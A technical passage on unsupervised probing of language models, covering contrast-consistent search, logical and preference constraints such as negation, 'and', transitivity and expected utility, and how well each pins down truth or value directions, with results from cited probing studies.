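Contrast-consistent search therefore identifies truth mostly by relying on an assumption about the model and the data, that truth is the most prominent feature that takes opposite values within a pair. The assumption is often correct for easy questions, where people can check it, but it can fail even when no one has inserted a distraction. On topic classification with the model T5-11B, every unsupervised method scored at about chance, although a labelled probe solved the task. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can also stop working when too many questions have the same right answer. Newer methods haven't removed the difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found none that reliably performed well on the three tests in *3 Challenges and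 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

A search for values could use the same anchor, but it would need a way to check that value is the most prominent difference within its pairs.

### What a rule for "and" adds

True and false play different roles in "and", unlike in negation, because "A and B" is true in only one of four cases. The table shows these cases, then the outputs a probe for falsehood would give for the same statements.

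| A | B | A and B | A, reversed | B, reversed | "A and B", reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

In the last three columns, the joined statement counts as true whenever at least one part does, which is the rule for "or". A probe for falsehood therefore breaks the rule for "and", so joining statements from opposite groups, as Burns and colleagues propose, can set the sign. This method relies on the meaning of "and", which people can agree on even when they disagree about every fact in the dataset.

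The proposal appears in an appendix as something that should work in principle. A rough calculation suggests that it could tolerate a fairly inaccurate probe. Suppose half of the statements are true, and the probe is right about 71% of them, with independent errors. If it puts two statements in opposite groups, the probability that one is true and the other false is 0.71² + 0.29², or 59%, and the probability that both are false is 21%. Joining them with "and" therefore produces a false statement about 79% of the time. If the probe is also right about 71% of joined statements, it puts about 62% of them in the false group, so a few hundred would almost certainly show which group is the false one. The calculation fails if the probe reacts to the word "and" itself, or if the model doesn't work out whether the joined statement is true.

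To see how much the rule excludes, take two logically independent statements, A and B. There are four possible worlds: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. If we treat statements as the same when they are true in the same worlds, there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions, ranging from "A and not A", which is true in no world, to "A or not A", which is true in all four. The 16 propositions form 8 pairs, each made up of a proposition and its negation. Negation consistency requires exactly one member of each pair to be true, which allows 2⁸ = 256 assignments.

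We also require "X and Y" to be true exactly when X and Y are both true. This makes "A and not A" false, because one of its parts is always false. Each possible world has a proposition that describes it completely, such as "A and not B". Two of these descriptions can't both be true, because joining them with "and" gives a contradiction. They can't all be false either, because then their four negations would all be true, and joining those also gives a contradiction. So exactly one description is true, and it determines whether each other proposition is true. Only 4 of the 256 assignments remain, one for each possible world.

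None of the four worlds is the reversal of another, because reversing any of them would make "A and not A" true. In this sense logic fixes the sign. But in one of the four, A and B both have the wrong truth value and every compound statement follows correctly from those values. If A is "Paris is in France" and B is "Cats are mammals", logic excludes a probe that marks every falsehood as true, but it permits one that consistently describes a world where Paris is not in France and cats are not mammals.

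The rule is also less informative than the drop from 256 to 4 suggests. For ten unrelated statements, negation alone left 1,024 assignments. Adding every rule of logic still leaves 1,024, one for each possible world, because the excluded assignments differ from the remaining ones only in the truth values they give compound statements. Logical links between the statements help a little. "All mammals have lungs", "Whales are mammals" and "Whales have lungs" have eight combinations of truth values, and logic excludes only the one in which the first two are true and the third is false.

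Only some of the probability rules about "and" fix the sign, meaning that they can rule out replacing every *p* with 1 − *p*. Suppose A has a probability of 0.8, B has 0.6, "A and B" has 0.5 and "A or B" has 0.9. One law of probability requires the first two to have the same total as the last two, and both totals are 1.4. The reversed probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which also satisfy this law because both totals are 0.6. But they break the law that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. A rule about values would need a similar asymmetry to set the sign of a value direction.

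### Other people's beliefs

Any logically consistent description of the world could also be what someone believes about it. Farquhar and colleagues object on this basis to future methods with more consistency rules. They expect such methods to avoid crude distractions like the word "Banana". But a model that predicts text well should be able to simulate what other people believe, and a feature representing a person's beliefs will satisfy much the same rules as one representing the model's own knowledge.

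Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be only a few such features, so that someone could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model trained on internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and it can represent a very large number of features. Their argument is conceptual, and they haven't counted the features. Real people also contradict themselves, so stricter consistency rules might exclude some accurate representations of their beliefs, but those rules could also exclude the model's own beliefs if they are inconsistent.

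Labels can narrow down the possible worlds, but only slowly if we treat statements separately. For ten independent statements, one label reduces 1,024 worlds to 512 and leaves the other nine statements undecided. A probe needs fewer labels because it relies on the assumption that one direction represents truth for every statement. If the assumption holds, a few labels on easy statements settle the hard ones as well. The probe's advantage therefore depends largely on whether the direction stays the same as statements become more complex.

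### Whether the same direction works for "not", "and" and "or"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this with simple negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with labeled affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on statements about a topic left out of training, and on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three layers of the model.

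| Topic | Affirmative (%) | Negated (%) | Negated, after more training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6 | 37.3–40.8 | 52.6–60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6 | 43.1–55.5 | 56.7–62.9 |

On the negated facts, the probes did worse than chance. If "not" had no effect on their outputs, they would score about 18%, because every correct answer would become incorrect and every incorrect answer correct. Their actual scores suggest that they partly tracked the claim without its negation. The result in the last column is harder to explain away, because those probes were trained on the labelled affirmative version of every test statement and on hundreds of labelled negations from the other topic, and they still did only slightly better than chance.

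Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found something that correlates with truth in the training statements, rather than truth itself. They expect more varied training data to help, but worry that the probes would fail again on the next unfamiliar kind of statement. They also tested contrast-consistent search, which sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, according to Farquhar and colleagues' summary of the result.

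Levinstein and Herrmann also object on conceptual grounds. Formal theories of belief assign probabilities to a whole family of propositions that includes the negation of each member, as the 16 propositions do. A probe that works only on affirmative sentences therefore measures something much narrower than belief. We also can't check a probe against a model's behaviour as we might with a person, because the model only produces text, which anything in the prompt can influence. For example, a prompt that calls Alice an expert makes her opinion relevant to the text the model produces. Levinstein and Herrmann still treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and they expect systems to track truth in many situations because it helps with other goals.

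Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negations comes from the model, not the probes. They used labels to train four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models, then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements.

| Models | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
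| Llama-2-13B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with and without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues set a low standard for success. A randomly chosen true statement only had to score higher than a randomly chosen false one more than 50% of the time. A direction that meets this standard points roughly the right way for negated statements, but may still classify them poorly. The measure also doesn't depend on where the boundary between true and false is set, whereas accuracy, which Levinstein and Herrmann used, does. All eight models belong to the Llama family, and none is the LLaMA 30b that gave the poor results. The comparison therefore supports the claim that better models represent truth more consistently, but doesn't fully explain the earlier failure.

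Bao and colleagues tested "and" and "or" only on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and the probes passed the same low standard on joined statements for every topic. The probes did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics. These results give some support to Burns and colleagues' way of setting the sign, which requires the direction to work for statements joined by "and". But these probes were trained with labels, and an unsupervised probe might have found a different direction.

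The probes also didn't create the distinction. When Bao and colleagues replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, the probes scored between 50% and 58% on statements about animals, compared with 100% for the trained model. In another test, they placed five answered questions before each new one. Making three of those answers wrong had almost no effect on how well the probes judged the last answer. At least in this model, the activations contain a signal of whether an answer is correct, and misleading context barely affects that signal, though an unsupervised search may find something else.

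That signal may still not be truth. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, because language models learn mostly by imitating human text. Tests with "not", "and" and "or" can't separate accepted beliefs from facts, since both mostly obey the same logic. Tests on common misconceptions can, but only on misconceptions that somebody has already recognised as false.

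## Transitivity of preference as a constraint on a value direction

Transitivity is a consistency rule for preferences. It requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. This rule excludes most patterns of choice between pairs of outcomes, but it doesn't narrow the search for a value direction, because every direction satisfies it, even one that only measures the length of a text.

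### From preferences to numbers

We write A ≻ B if someone strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B if they are indifferent between the two. If either holds, A is at least as good as B for that person. Theories of preference usually start from these rules:

- Asymmetry: if A ≻ B, then B ≻ A is false.
- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≻ B, B ≻ A or A ∼ B.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

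Philosophers usually treat asymmetry as part of what "prefer" means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Completeness is more demanding. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person asked to choose between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda has no answer, but that doesn't make her indifferent between them.

If preferences among finitely many outcomes are complete and transitive, we can represent them with a utility function *u*, so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when A ≻ B. For example, we can let *u*(A) be the number of outcomes that A is at least as good as, including A itself. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so *u*(A) > *u*(B). If A ∼ B, their counts are equal.

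The table applies this to one person's ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst.

| Outcome | Utility by counting | Another utility function | Words in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient makes a full recovery. | 4 | 100 | 6 |
| The patient recovers but loses some hearing. | 3 | 90 | 7 |
| The patient survives but has to stay in hospital for a year. | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| The patient dies. | 1 | 0 | 3 |

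Both utility functions represent the same preferences because they put the outcomes in the same order. Preferences between outcomes determine only this order, so the large gap between 90 and 10 means nothing unless we also consider preferences between lotteries.

### The money-pump argument

The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and a more detailed version to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955. Suppose a collector owns stamp A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, and then A for B and 10 cents. She accepts each trade and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less.

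This version fails if she looks ahead, as Gustafsson acknowledges in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If she knows about all three offers, she can predict that she would accept the last one. Accepting the second offer would then mean paying to get A back, and she prefers C to A, so she declines it and keeps C.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dealer first offers to go away for 10 cents. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. She reasons backwards:

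1. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
2. Refusing B would therefore get her C, so she would take B, which she prefers to C.
3. Refusing to pay now would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B, even at a cost of 10 cents, so she pays.

She has paid for a stamp that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. To conclude that her preferences are irrational, the argument needs these premises:

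- Someone who prefers A to B would still prefer A after paying some small enough amount for it.
- A rational person predicts her own later choices and takes them into account, at least where she can reach those choices without acting irrationally.
- Only the options that are still open matter to a choice, not those she has already given up.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
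- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if no such dealer ever appears.

Critics can reject the premise about open options. The collector could decide at the start to refuse every trade and stick to that plan, even though she would prefer C when the dealer offers it. Gustafsson argues that this defence has problems when worked out in detail, but it is a real alternative to giving up the cyclic preferences.

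Whether the offers are possible also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying at home as a coward is a separate outcome, there is no cycle. But if we may always redescribe outcomes in this way, no behaviour can violate transitivity. Gustafsson separates two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, so applying his rule already requires a judgment about what is worth caring about.

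The classic argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose someone who cares only about taste can't tell one lump of sugar in her coffee from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but not between one and three. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preference. Gustafsson tries to cover such cases with further offers and premises.

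Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns how rational agents should choose. Searching for a value direction inside a language model also requires that the model's preferences actually be transitive, which only measurement can establish.

### Temkin and Rachels's case for cycles

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny that "better than" is transitive even for an ideal judge. Rachels (1998) argues from a series of painful experiences. The first is one year of agony. Each later experience is slightly milder but lasts 100 times as long, until the 26th is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each experience seems worse than the one before it, because the small relief doesn't make up for the much longer duration. Yet the last seems better than the first. Rachels's explanation is that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind, so the mild pain never adds up to agony.

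One objection is that the intensity might fall by smaller and smaller amounts and never reach a mild level. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson replies that people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain, and that we can choose steps of equal size anyway. This keeps the argument valid, but Carlson leaves open whether the judgments it relies on are right.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues that in a series of experiences with ever milder but longer pain, it can't be true both that each is worse than the one before and that the last is better than the first. He starts with a year of agony and enough ecstasy, say three years, to make the whole neither good nor bad. Each later experience has the same ecstasy, but its pain is slightly milder and lasts twice as long as in the one before. If each experience is worse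 than the one before, some of them are soon bad. Anything worse than a bad experience is also bad, so the last experience must be bad too. But it also seems better than the first, which isn't bad. Something bad would then be better than something that isn't bad.

This is a strong reason to reject at least one of the judgments, though it doesn't show which one. Nebel tentatively compares the series to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, attributes the intuitions to people's reliance on similarity when they compare options, which may lead them to neglect the small difference in intensity between neighbouring experiences.

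A value direction assigns each outcome a single number, and an ordering by number can't contain a cycle. If Rachels and Temkin are right, then, no direction can represent betterness correctly across the whole series. Even if they are wrong, a model trained on human writing may represent the cyclic judgments that many people make. Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that transitivity can fail even when values never change with context, if they have several dimensions that don't simply add up. Searching for a single direction assumes that the value doesn't violate transitivity in this way.

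### What the rule excludes

Suppose there are no ties, so that one outcome in every pair is preferred. Four outcomes form six pairs, which allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of choice. The transitive patterns are exactly the rankings from best to worst, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them. Transitivity excludes the other 40 because each contains a cycle.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Transitive patterns |
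|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

For ten outcomes, only about one in ten million patterns of pairwise choices is transitive, so the rule is very restrictive if we observe raw choices. But it allows all 3,628,800 possible rankings, including those that put death above recovery. That is far more than the 1,024 assignments that negation consistency allowed for ten statements.

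Transitivity is more useful for extending a small set of labels. If we know that someone prefers A to B and B to C, we can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. Each answer at best halves the number of possible rankings, so ranking ten outcomes takes at least 22 well-chosen comparisons, which is still less than half of the 45 pairs. Logically independent statements each need their own label, because the truth of one can't be inferred from the truth of the others.

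The rule also doesn't distinguish a ranking from its reversal. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C, reversing them gives C ≻ B, B ≻ A and C ≻ A, which are transitive too. The 24 rankings of four outcomes therefore form 12 pairs of opposites. Adding asymmetry and completeness doesn't help, because they too treat "better" and "worse" the same way, whereas the rule for "and" treats true and false differently.

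### Why every direction passes

In a search for a value direction, however, transitivity doesn't exclude even the 40 cyclic patterns. Suppose a probe projects the activation of each outcome's text onto a direction *w*, and we rank the outcomes by the result. Then

$$w \cdot a(A) > w \cdot a(B) \;\text{ and }\; w \cdot a(B) > w \cdot a(C) \;\Rightarrow\; w \cdot a(A) > w \cdot a(C)$$

This is true of any three numbers, whatever the direction represents. For example, a direction that tracks text length ranks the four hospital outcomes by their word counts, 12, 7, 6 and 3. It therefore ranks a year in hospital above a full recovery, but the ranking still satisfies transitivity, asymmetry and completeness.

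A loss that penalised cycles would be zero for this direction, for a direction that represents value, and for a random direction. The same is true of a more complicated probe, as long as it outputs one number per outcome. This is worse than the situation for truth, where negation consistency at least excluded the topic direction in the toy model.

### Scoring comparisons instead of outcomes

Transitivity can rule out some candidate directions if the probe takes a whole comparison, such as "A is better than B", as a single input. The probe then gives each comparison its own probability, *p*(A ≻ B), and these probabilities need not fit a ranking.

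A feature that tracks which of two football teams won their last match could fail the transitivity test, and so could some features we might want to find. Suppose three people rank three outcomes as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A probe that accurately represented the majority's preferences would therefore violate transitivity, even though those preferences are a reasonable example of represented values.

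Any feature that indicates which outcome has more of some quantity still satisfies the rule. For example, if a probe gives "A is better than B" a high probability whenever A has the longer description, its answers are transitive.

The probe must also be free to treat a comparison as more than the difference between two scores. Suppose it calculates

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (a(A) - a(B))\big)$$

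Each outcome then has one number again, so transitivity rules nothing out. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign inside σ, and σ(*t*) + σ(−*t*) = 1, so the two probabilities also always sum to one.

That second condition is negation consistency applied to a comparative sentence. If there are no ties and the outcomes are comparable, "B is better than A" is true exactly when "A is better than B" is false. The probabilities should then satisfy

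$$p(A \succ B) + p(B \succ A) = 1$$

Asymmetry requires the two probabilities to add up to at most one, because the two sentences can't both be true, and completeness without ties requires them to add up to at least one. If someone can't compare the pyramids with the panda, neither sentence describes her preferences. The right probabilities are then 0 and 0, and the consistency loss gives them its maximum penalty of 1.

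So the rule that a preference for A over B contradicts a preference for B over A adds no constraint that a search for truth doesn't already have. A probe that succeeds on these sentences detects whether the model represents a claim about value as true. As before, it could instead have found another representation that fits the rule, such as what somebody else thinks is better.

### An early proposal to search for preferences

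Hänni (2023) proposed a general version of the unsupervised search in *Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape*. The method is to write down the relations a concept should satisfy, then look for features inside a model that satisfy them. Contrast-consistent search does this for truth. Hänni, writing for a team that included Walter Laurito, suggested doing the same for preferences, utilities and several other concepts.

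For preferences, the team would look for a feature that scores pairs of options. The team modelled completeness on negation consistency and transitivity on modus ponens. Under modus ponens, "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" can't all be true, just as A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A can't all hold under transitivity.

One possible loss is the product of the probabilities of A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, which together form a cycle. If each is 0.9, the loss is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the probability of C ≻ A is 0.1 instead, the loss falls to 0.081. Including the opposite cycle, A ≻ C, C ≻ B and B ≻ A, adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 in the second case, for a total of 0.09. Reversing all the preferences swaps the two products, so the total doesn't change.

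Hänni also proposed to restrict the search to features that the model uses in its own computation. This sensibly narrows the huge number of possible rankings, since the rules then only have to separate preferences from the model's other features. But the model probably computes many quantities, and transitivity can't separate preferences from any of them. The proposal covered choices between lotteries and included two further rules, but Hänni conceded that ranking lotteries by the average value of any quantity satisfies all the rules. Hänni suggested prompting or fine-tuning the model to make preferences more salient, but identifying them would then depend on the prompt or the training. The team had not yet run these experiments.

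### Contrast-Consistent Ranking

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the most direct adaptation of contrast-consistent search to rankings in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. They wanted to recover orderings encoded in a model, such as countries by size, without giving the probe the correct order. A single ranking of eight items provides 28 pairs to compare, whereas contrast-consistent search needs a separate question for each pair of texts.

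Their pairwise method hardly changes the original search. Each prompt is a question about whether one item exceeds another on some criterion, with "Yes" and "No" as the two answers, and the probe is trained to minimise the original consistency and confidence losses.

The pointwise methods use one text per item, such as "The size of China is", followed by a blank. The probe gives each item a score *s* between 0 and 1. One version adapts a margin loss, which for two items simplifies to

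$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\{0,\; m - |s_A - s_B|\}$$

With the margin *m* set to 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 have no loss, while scores of 0.5 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.1. The loss pushes scores apart but does not favor either order. Any direction along which the items are well spread out can fit all the pairs, although Stoehr and colleagues expected consistency to come from fitting them all with one probe.

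Another pointwise version, the triplet loss, takes three items and requires the distances from one of them to the other two to differ by at least the margin. Replacing every score *s* with 1 − *s* leaves the distances unchanged, so both losses have a sign ambiguity.

The listwise method considers all items together. For four items, it gives each item four scores, which should be close to 1 up to the item's rank and close to 0 after that.

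| Item's rank | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The consistency loss penalizes columns that don't have these totals, and the confidence loss pushes each score towards 0 or 1. Together they push the probe to use each rank once. But swapping two items doesn't change the totals, so all 24 rankings have the same loss.

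Stoehr and colleagues introduced the listwise method because they thought pairwise and pointwise objectives don't guarantee transitivity. They were right about the pairwise method, whose answers can form a cycle, but pointwise probes give each item a single score, which guarantees transitivity.

They tested the methods on six datasets:

| Dataset | Rankings | Average items | Example of a criterion |
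|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFacts | 2 | 6.00 | Size of numbers |
| ScalarAdj | 38 | 4.47 | Intensity of adjectives |
| WikiLists | 69 | 9.23 | Size of countries |
| SynthContext | 2 | 6.00 | Wealth of people described in the prompt |
| Reviews | 805 | 5.00 | Stance of product reviews |
| EntSalience | 362 | 7.50 | Prominence of people and organisations in a news text |

The probes generally ranked items more accurately than the models' own answers did for DeBERTa and GPT-2, which had 100 and 124 million parameters. Their advantage over the answers of MPT-7B, which had 7 billion parameters, was smaller, which suggests that simply asking a larger model might work about as well. Among the probes, those trained with the triplet loss gave the best results. These are early results from models far smaller than today's.

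The scoring also made the probes look better than they were. Stoehr and colleagues treated a ranking and its reverse as the same and, like Burns and colleagues, used whichever direction scored better, so chance is above 50%. Under this rule, a random ranking of five items, the average length in the review dataset, gets about 66% of pairs right. They give 0 as the baseline for their other measure, Kendall's tau, but a random ranking of five items averages about 0.33. They scored prompting the same way, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the probes did better.

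Probes trained on some rankings were also tested on others from the same dataset. They transferred best where the tasks were alike, as in ScalarAdj and Reviews, and performed nearly as well as supervised probes. This suggests that the probes detect more than an accidental spread among the items of one list.

The criterion in the prompt was the main information identifying the correct order. WikiLists contains rankings of countries by area, population and unemployment rate. If we use the same countries for each ranking, the losses have exactly the same form, and only the word in the prompt indicates which order is correct. The prompt also named the criterion, sentiment, in the example closest to a scale of value, which ranks six adjectives from "horrible" to "awesome".

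Stoehr and colleagues respond to Farquhar's concern about salience by saying they mainly want accurate rankings. That is reasonable for product reviews, because the rankings can be checked against customers' ratings. We could apply the same method to outcomes with a prompt such as "The moral goodness of this outcome is", and a good result would probably show how the model applies those words. It would be evidence of represented values, by whichever standard the prompt evokes. Driving values are harder to find this way, because we don't know which word, if any, would make the model represent the quantity that guides its own behaviour.

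## Expected utility and desirability as stronger constraints

Transitivity couldn't exclude any direction because it concerns only the order of outcomes. Expected utility theory adds rules about uncertain prospects, such as an operation that may cure a patient or kill him. A prospect's score must be the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible results, and a direction can fail that test. But a direction that measures the expected amount of anything passes, whether it measures money, paperclips or suffering.

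### From lotteries to a scale

A lottery is a prospect whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences between lotteries fit a numerical scale. They kept completeness and transitivity and added two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states roughly as follows:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
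- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery, and changing nothing else, doesn't make the lottery worse.

Their theorem is that someone's preferences obey all four rules exactly when some utility function *u* ranks every lottery by its expected utility:

$$U(L) = p_1\,u(O_1) + p_2\,u(O_2) + \dots$$

Here the lottery *L* gives outcome *O₁* with probability *p₁*, and so on. The function is unique except that we may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

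Expected utility also constrains the gaps between utilities. In the hospital example, the utilities 100, 90, 10 and 0 give the same ranking as 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the patient is indifferent between recovering with some hearing loss and an operation with a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death. The utility of hearing loss must then equal the expected utility of the operation. On the first scale, that is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, which matches the utility given to hearing loss. On the second, it is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, so the value of 3 is wrong.

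The free choice of scale becomes a problem when we combine the preferences of several people. Two people can rank all lotteries identically even though one finds the options wonderful or horrifying and the other hardly cares. We therefore can't determine from their preferences alone how much weight to give each person, and a direction for what people value overall would need another way to set those weights.

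Many people also break the independence rule. In a version of Maurice Allais's example, a draw picks one of 100 tickets. People tend to prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. But they also tend to prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The first preference requires

$$0.34\,u(\$2400) > 0.33\,u(\$2500) + 0.01\,u(\$0)$$

and the second requires the opposite. No utility function fits both, so a direction that accurately represented how most people feel about these gambles would fail the test.

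As with transitivity, one can excuse the violation by redescribing the outcomes. In this case, one could say that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. Anyone testing a direction should therefore decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same.

### The averaging rule as a test of a direction

For a direction *w* and a lottery between A and B, the rule is

$$w \cdot a(L) = p\; w \cdot a(A) + (1-p)\; w \cdot a(B)$$

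Nothing guarantees this, because the model computes the activation of the lottery's text separately from those of the two outcomes. The direction that tracks text length, which passed the transitivity test, fails here. "The patient makes a full recovery" has 6 words and "The patient dies" has 3, so an even chance of each should score 4.5. But "There is a 50% chance that the patient makes a full recovery and a 50% chance that the patient dies" has 20 words. Subtracting a constant from the scores of all lottery texts wouldn't help, because changing the chance of recovery from 90% to 10% should lower the score from 5.7 to 3.3, but the text has 20 words in both cases.

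Now take a lottery with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B, where the two outcomes differ in three quantities.

| Quantity | In A | In B | Expected amount | Its negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars earned | 800 | 400 | 500 | −500 |
| Paperclips made | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | −400 |
| Hours of suffering | 40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

A direction that tracks any of these expected amounts passes, and so does its reverse, because an expected amount is by definition a probability-weighted average. In a talk on the mathematics of such rankings, Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, gives the expected value of a function as the standard example of a ranking that averages. The function can be anything, which is the difficulty Hänni conceded when proposing to search for preferences by the rules they satisfy.

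Mixtures pass too. If we move everything to one side, the rule becomes

$$w \cdot \big[a(L) - p\,a(A) - (1-p)\,a(B)\big] = 0$$

which is one linear equation in *w* for each lottery. If two directions satisfy all the equations, so does any weighted sum of them. A model that tracks expected money and expected suffering along separate directions therefore also has passing directions for money minus suffering, money plus suffering, and every other exchange rate between the two. The rule could identify a single direction, up to its sign and scale, only if the model tracked the expected amount of just one thing. As with a truth probe, we would also have to check the direction on new lotteries, because some direction will fit a small enough set exactly.

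The test can also reject a direction that ranks every lottery correctly. Suppose death has a utility of 0 and recovery 100, and the model represents the square of expected utility. Death then scores 0, recovery scores 10,000, and an even chance of either scores 2,500. These scores are in the right order, but under the rule the lottery should score 5,000, the average of its two outcomes. The theorem guarantees only that a scale with this averaging property exists, and a model might not use it.

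We could avoid this by testing only the independence rule, which concerns order, but then we could no longer rule out text length. Replacing one outcome in a lottery with one that has a longer description also lengthens the lottery's description, so length obeys independence. Length fails continuity because a lottery's description is longer than the description of any of its outcomes, so it can never equal the length of a description that falls between them.

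### Desirability and its negation rule

Few texts state probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage proposed a theory of choice that does not need them to be given. In this theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and a person must have preferences between all such assignments, including absurd ones. For example, if one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, there must be an act that has this outcome when the weather is cold.

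Richard Jeffrey's theory, first published in 1965, has no such acts. Each proposition has both a probability *P* and a desirability *V*, and a person only has to rank the propositions she considers possible. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* defends the theory partly for this reason. The theory also suits a probe, which reads one text at a time.

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, defines the desirability of a proposition as the utility we expect on the condition that it is true. It measures how welcome the news would be. If A and B can't both be true,

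$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

so "A or B" is never better or worse news than both of its parts. To get a rule about negation, let B be "not A". The two probabilities add up to 1, which removes the denominator, and "A or not A" is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens:

$$P(A)\,V(A) + P(\text{not } A)\,V(\text{not } A) = V(\text{tautology})$$

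We can set the right-hand side to 0, since learning something that had to be true is neither good news nor bad. Let A be "The patient makes a full recovery", with probability 0.25 and desirability 6. Then 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so 0.75 × *V*(not A) must be −1.5, and *V*(not A) = −2. The bad news is milder than the good news because it was more likely.

Reversing both signs gives 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0, so someone who hopes the patient won't recover satisfies the rule equally well. The rule for "or" doesn't set the sign here, although such rules could set the sign of a truth direction. If the desirability of "A or B" lies between those of A and B, it still does after we reverse all three. Reversed preferences also satisfy the four rules of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

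This is the closest counterpart to negation consistency, but it is weaker because it involves an extra unknown, *P*(A). If we don't know *P*(A), then for any positive *V*(A) and negative *V*(not A), some probability satisfies the rule. For values of 6 and −2, that probability is 0.25, and for 6 and −6 it is 0.5. The rule only excludes cases where A and not A are both good news or both bad news.

Jeffrey shows that one natural, simpler rule, which doesn't mention probability, fails. The rule is that if A is better news than B, then "not B" is better news than "not A". His counterexample is someone who prefers death to dishonour and means to kill himself if dishonoured.

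| Dead tomorrow? | Dishonoured today? | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.33 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.33 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.01 | −100 |
| no | no | 0.33 | 10 |

Being dead has a desirability of 0.5 and being dishonoured −2.9, so death is better news than dishonour. But not being dead has a desirability of 6.8 and not being dishonoured 5.5, so survival is also better news than honour. He is almost sure to die if dishonoured, so if he survives, he almost certainly keeps his honour too. A loss that enforced the simpler rule would penalise a probe for representing these preferences correctly.

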